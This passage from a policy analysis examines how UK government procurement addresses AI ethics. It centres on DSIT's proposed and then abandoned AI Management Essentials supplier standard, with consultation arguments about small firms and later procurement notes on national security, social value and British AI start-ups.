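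The Cabinet Office allows buyers to write their own scored questions about AI, which partly addresses the problem. But a buyer with little expertise is likely to just copy the sample question. The Cabinet Office could have reduced this risk by adding a scored version, with advice on when to use it.

Disclosure still has some merit as a first step, because a buyer cannot set conditions for a system it does not know about. A short factual question takes a small firm little effort to answer. Bidders may also be franker when their answers are not scored, although the prospect of extra checks gives them a reason to say less. Sanchez-Graells himself called the warning about AI in ordinary services "adequate and potentially helpful", and credited the note with raising awareness and collecting the government's scattered guidance in one place.

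The case would be stronger if buyers had to publish the answers or send them to the Cabinet Office. The note requires neither, so the government cannot use the answers to learn how much AI its suppliers use or to decide what a compulsory requirement should contain.

### The 2026 note on national security

The government does not appear to have replaced PPN 017. By late November 2026, the change log for the UK Government's *Procurement Policy Notes* had reached PPN 026 and listed no withdrawal or new version of PPN 017.

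One of the newer notes, the UK Government's *PPN 025* (2026), published on 19 June 2026, covers national security in four sectors, including AI. It is an "action note", unlike PPN 017, which is an "information note". Under the note, departments should identify the relevant purchases, consult DSIT early and, where they can justify it, use an exemption that frees a contract from some or all of the Procurement Act's rules. The UK Government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025 Protecting the UK's national security* (2026) sets the threshold for AI at £5 million. Above that, the note covers AI hardware, AI in critical infrastructure, and AI that processes sensitive or personal information.

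The Cabinet Office describes this as part of a "more interventionist, market-shaping approach" to procurement. So the government now accepts the premise of recommendation 5, that it can influence the AI market through what it buys, but it is pursuing secure supply rather than public standards. The two aims could conflict. The public has good reason to want to know about a large system that processes health or biometric records, but the exemption may allow a department to set aside transparency rules when buying one. The department would have to justify this case by case and should keep a written record of its reasons.

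### The public register and the Committee's successor

On recommendation 8, about disclosing AI systems, DSIT pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. After a pilot, the government announced in February 2024 that all departments would have to use the standard, and that it planned to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. The requirement answers much of the Committee's complaint about openness, provided that departments comply. The public body, not the supplier, publishes the record, so a department that relies on its supplier for the details should require them in the contract. The records include information on impact assessments, but the Committee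 had asked for the assessments themselves to be compulsory and published.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission took over the functions of the Committee on Standards in Public Life on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Ethics and Integrity Commission*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the change as strengthening and reforming the Committee. The Commission could ask the government for another update on the 2020 recommendations, but it does not appear to have taken up AI. Allott (2025), in *PM asks Ethics and Integrity Commission to help public bodies*, reported that one of its first main tasks would be codes of conduct for the "Hillsborough Law", a bill to impose a duty of candour on public bodies and officials. Markson (2026), in *Ethics watchdog to help public bodies develop culture of 'everyday selflessness'*, reported that the Commission set out in July 2026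 how it would help public bodies with these codes.

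## The supplier standard that was proposed and dropped

In February 2024, DSIT told the Committee that it would launch the AI Management Essentials (AIME) scheme later that year. The scheme would set a "minimum good practice standard" for companies selling AI products and services. The government would then consult on making the standard mandatory in public procurement, so that its purchasing power encouraged responsible innovation in the wider economy.

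The proposed mandatory standard came closer to recommendation 5 than anything the government had offered before. The AI purchasing system and PPN 017 both left it to buyers to raise ethics, whereas the standard would have covered every company selling AI to the public sector, even if its customers had not considered the subject. But it would have been an entry condition, so buyers would still have had to write their own award criteria and contract terms.

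### What DSIT drafted

The plan was weaker by the time a draft appeared on 6 November 2024, four months after a general election changed the government. DSIT had meant to launch the standard first and then consult on making it mandatory. Its consultation document, *AI Management Essentials* (2024), said that the tool would not be mandatory and that there "may be opportunities to explore" building it into procurement. The intended audience had also grown from companies that sell AI to any organisation that develops, provides or uses it, particularly small firms and start-ups.

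The draft is a multiple-choice questionnaire with just over fifty questions in ten sections. Three sections cover a firm's internal processes: its record of AI systems, its AI policy and its approach to fairness. Five cover risk: impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation and data protection. The last two cover how people can report problems and what the firm tells customers and other outsiders about its systems. DSIT drew the content from the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards body NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It had tested a prototype in three pilots with industry.

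For each of these questions, a firm would answer that it does so for all its AI systems, for some or for none:

- Does it have ways to detect unfair outcomes, judged by its own definitions of fairness?
- Has it defined the conditions under which it would have to stop developing or using a system?
- If it buys pretrained systems from other companies, does it have records of all the data used to train them?

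DSIT designed the questions to assess how a company manages AI, not the products it sells. A firm selling software that flags benefit claims could truthfully report having an AI policy, a risk assessment process and a complaints procedure even if the software flagged disabled claimants too often. Good management makes that less likely, but the buyer would still have to test the software.

None of the questions covers whether a firm can explain an individual result or how much human decision-making remains, so a supplier could have met the new standard without addressing either. CCS had included both in its 2020 letter of understanding.

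Firms would have assessed themselves and received no certificate. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements, but left both out of the consultation. Respondents therefore had to comment on a possible procurement requirement without knowing what score, if any, a supplier would need.

### The argument over small firms

The consultation closed on 29 January 2025, and DSIT analysed 65 responses. According to DSIT's consultation page, *AI Management Essentials tool*, they came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academia and legal services.

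DSIT summarised the consultation responses in *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025). An "overwhelming majority" agreed that a procurement requirement would give companies a strong incentive to adopt good practice. Most also thought it could harm competition, mainly by placing a disproportionate burden on small firms. DSIT gave no figures for either view and did not say how many respondents were small firms or how many sold to the government, so the summary does not show how strongly small suppliers objected.

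ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, said in its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) that small firms would score lower and receive longer lists of improvements because their processes tend to be less developed. DSIT had suggested that a chief technology officer or AI ethics officer might help complete the form, but few small businesses employ either. They would probably have to pay consultants, and could lose contracts to larger competitors that already had the right processes.

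ICAEW also pointed out that most small firms use AI rather than build it, and that many would struggle to understand the questions. This is a good criticism of a tool meant for every business. It is a weaker criticism of a procurement requirement, which would apply only to firms selling AI to the government, because those firms should know what an AI system is. The objection is stronger for a start-up that builds its product on a large developer's model, since the start-up may be unable to find out what data trained the model, however well it manages its own work. Several respondents asked for a separate set of questions for such cases.

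BCS, the professional body for IT, asked six specialists for their views, and they disagreed. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) records that Gill Ringland expected the requirement to add to small firms' workload, while larger companies could simply cite their compliance with international standards. Alan Brown thought it would not harm competition, because the questions covered essential information that any vendor should provide. Steve Sands also supported the requirement and noted that forcing firms to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 would be much more burdensome.

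The Local Government Association's *DSIT Consultation*, a joint response with three other local government bodies, argued that AIME would be considerably stronger if it were mandatory across public sector procurement. A few large vendors dominate the market for council technology, and councils often struggle to get information from them. The association therefore wanted the standard to bind large suppliers too, although DSIT had designed it mainly for small ones. It also thought AIME could encourage more small firms to enter the market. That is plausible, since a little-known new company has more need of a recognised way to show that it is competent.

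### Checking the answers

Supporters and critics agreed that self-assessment was a weakness. ICAEW noted that a firm could answer "yes" to everything without supplying evidence, whether or not the processes existed. It suggested certification might work better. Brown warned that vendors might give superficial answers unless procurement teams had the expertise to interpret them. In DSIT's own summary, respondents said some form of audit would be necessary.

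An audit would make the standard more credible but more expensive, and small firms would struggle most with the cost. The Local Government Association suggested a reasonable way to limit this problem. Every supplier could upload supporting documents, and outside auditors would verify the answers where the intended use was high-risk. CCS and similar purchasing bodies could coordinate the checks so that councils would not each have to examine the same company. The association also proposed a public list of certified firms.

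Even this would not have covered AI added after the contract was signed. The association reported that existing suppliers were increasingly adding AI to their products without any new procurement. An entry condition does not apply to those suppliers until they next bid, so a buyer would also need a contract term requiring them to disclose the change and perhaps repeat the assessment.

### The decision to drop it

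The government's response is dated December 2025, but DSIT published it on 6 February 2026, just over a year after the consultation closed. DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME and "therefore will not be making it a requirement" of government procurement.

The department's main reason for dropping the standard was that one questionnaire could not suit organisations of every size and role. It accepted that the scope was too broad and some of the language too technical. It also cited existing support for businesses, such as the government-funded Bridge AI programme, and acknowledged the concern about burdens on small firms.

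These are good reasons to redesign the tool, but they do little to justify abandoning a supplier standard. Much of the tool's breadth came from DSIT's decision to include organisations that only use AI. A version for companies selling to the government could have been shorter, more specific and closer to what DSIT had promised the Committee. Most respondents liked the tool, and many thought careful implementation could reduce the harm to competition. They suggested adjusting the requirements to the size of the firm or the value of the contract, and phasing them in. DSIT reported these suggestions and the call for an audit, but did not explain why it rejected them.

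It did promise to consider the feedback in future procurement policy. It also planned new guidance on basic AI governance, mainly for small firms that deploy AI. This guidance could help a small business choose and manage a chatbot, but it would not set a standard for companies that sell chatbots to government departments.

DSIT gave no date for this guidance. The consultation page, last updated on the day the response came out, does not link to any, and it is unclear whether DSIT has published it elsewhere. According to IT Brief UK, the government announced a £100 million expansion of the Bridge AI programme in June 2026, including support with AI assurance and implementation guidance. That may meet some of the same need, but the programme supports businesses and does not set a condition of sale.

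### Whether thresholds would have worked

Six months later, in August 2026, the government used a threshold to answer a very similar objection. It removed the weighting for "social value", the wider benefits to society that departments consider when they score bids, from contracts worth less than £1 million. The UK government's *Government orders that public spending must back British jobs and skills* says the rules will not typically apply to the work that smaller firms bid for. The Federation of Small Businesses welcomed the change. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told Civil Society, a news outlet for charities, that smaller organisations often lacked the resources to supply all the information the old rules required.

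A similar limit would have spared many small AI suppliers, but not all. In *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies, expected most contracts under its new scheme for start-ups to be worth about £1 million to £3 million. An exemption based on firm size would cover these start-ups, whatever the value of the contract. Neither exemption would fully protect a small firm that supplies part of a larger company's product, because the larger company would need information from that firm to answer AIME's questions about third-party systems.

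The bigger problem is that price and headcount are poor measures of risk. A £1 million threshold would exempt a £40,000-a-year program that scored thousands of benefit claimants. The government could have avoided this by combining a threshold with the Local Government Association's approach, so that small, low-risk contracts were exempt and high-risk systems needed independent checks whatever their price. Small firms selling high-risk systems would still have faced a cost, but the government could have subsidised advice, as ICAEW suggested, or paid for the checks.

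A phased start would have given firms time to prepare and let the government test the effect on competition. The government could have applied the requirement first to large suppliers to central government, then extended it to small firms and compared how many of them bid before and after. Thresholds and phasing would have addressed much of the objection about small firms, but neither would have made suppliers' answers more reliable.

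### Purchasing for security, jobs and domestic industry

While the government was dropping the supplier standard, it was making more use of its purchasing power for other purposes. Ministers announced the June 2026 guidance on national security in HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026), which put public procurement at about £400 billion a year. They argued that earlier governments had focused too much on short-term needs and upfront costs, and had left the country exposed to global supply chain shocks.

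For AI, the main concern is access to computing power. According to the UK government's guidance, the UK cannot guarantee the access it needs for national security without enough control over computing infrastructure, and a few global suppliers shape the market for advanced hardware. Before starting a purchase covered by the guidance, a department should assess how critical the service is, how concentrated the market is and what would happen if supply failed. DSIT has developed a common classification of AI products for buyers and suppliers.

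The guidance sets no ethical terms for AI suppliers. It covers AI that processes personal records because misuse could cause harm, and the government lists contractual protections and checks on the supplier among the ways departments could respond. But departments have to judge the risk in terms of national security, and bias or a lack of explanation would rarely qualify as a national security risk.

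The August rules on jobs and skills are more demanding. Under the UK government's *Procurement Policy Note 026 The Social Value Model* (2026), central government departments and their arm's-length bodies should give social value at least 10% of the total score on contracts worth between £1 million and £5 million, and at least 20% on those worth £5 million or more. They choose from six criteria: good jobs, working conditions, pay, training, progression at work and the supply of future workers. The rules apply to procurements that begin on or after 1 January 2027, if a criterion is relevant to the contract and proportionate.

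Departments should also monitor whether the winning bidder delivers what it promised. On contracts of £5 million or more, they should set at least one performance indicator for social value and publish the results at least once a year. They can consider poor results when deciding whether there are grounds to exclude the supplier from future tenders.

This closely resembles the method the Committee had proposed for ethical standards, but none of the six criteria concerns the ethics of AI. A supplier can earn points for creating jobs in a high-growth sector such as AI, but not for testing its system for bias. Buyers may still add their own ethics criterion, though on the largest contracts it would fall within the remaining 80% of the score, along with price and quality.

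The government could have written a comparable rule for AI. Procurement law requires award criteria to relate to the subject of the contract, and evidence that the system on offer is fair to people clearly meets that requirement. AIME's questions about a company's general management would have been harder to justify as award criteria, which is another reason AIME made more sense as an entry condition.

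The UK government is also using procurement to support British AI companies. In June it made an advance commitment to buy £150 million of novel AI chips from start-ups and British firms, as set out in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. On 31 August it opened the first competitions in a scheme worth up to £100 million, announced in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. UK-registered start-ups and other small firms building AI in the UK can apply. Winners develop and test new technology with a public body as their customer, and keep the intellectual property.

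The scheme removes several obstacles that small suppliers usually face. It has no minimum requirements for turnover, assets or cash reserves, and firms with cash-flow problems may receive some of the money upfront. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million. These terms suggest that the government could also have helped small firms meet an ethical standard, since it was willing to adapt its purchasing to their needs.

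Neither the announcement nor the scheme's page, Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, lists any ethical conditions for suppliers, though the competition guidance or the contracts may contain some. Such conditions would matter most in the competition for health service AI, where firms may build systems that coordinate care or support decisions. The other competitions cover defence, more efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

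The scheme comes closest to the Committee's concerns in its competition on agents. The government, working with the National Cyber Security Centre, wants to buy either a method that helps security chiefs judge the risks of a particular agent or controls that reduce those risks. A good method could help public bodies write better requirements when they buy agents. But the competition covers cyber security and operational resilience, so the method would not show a buyer whether an agent treats people fairly or can explain its decisions.
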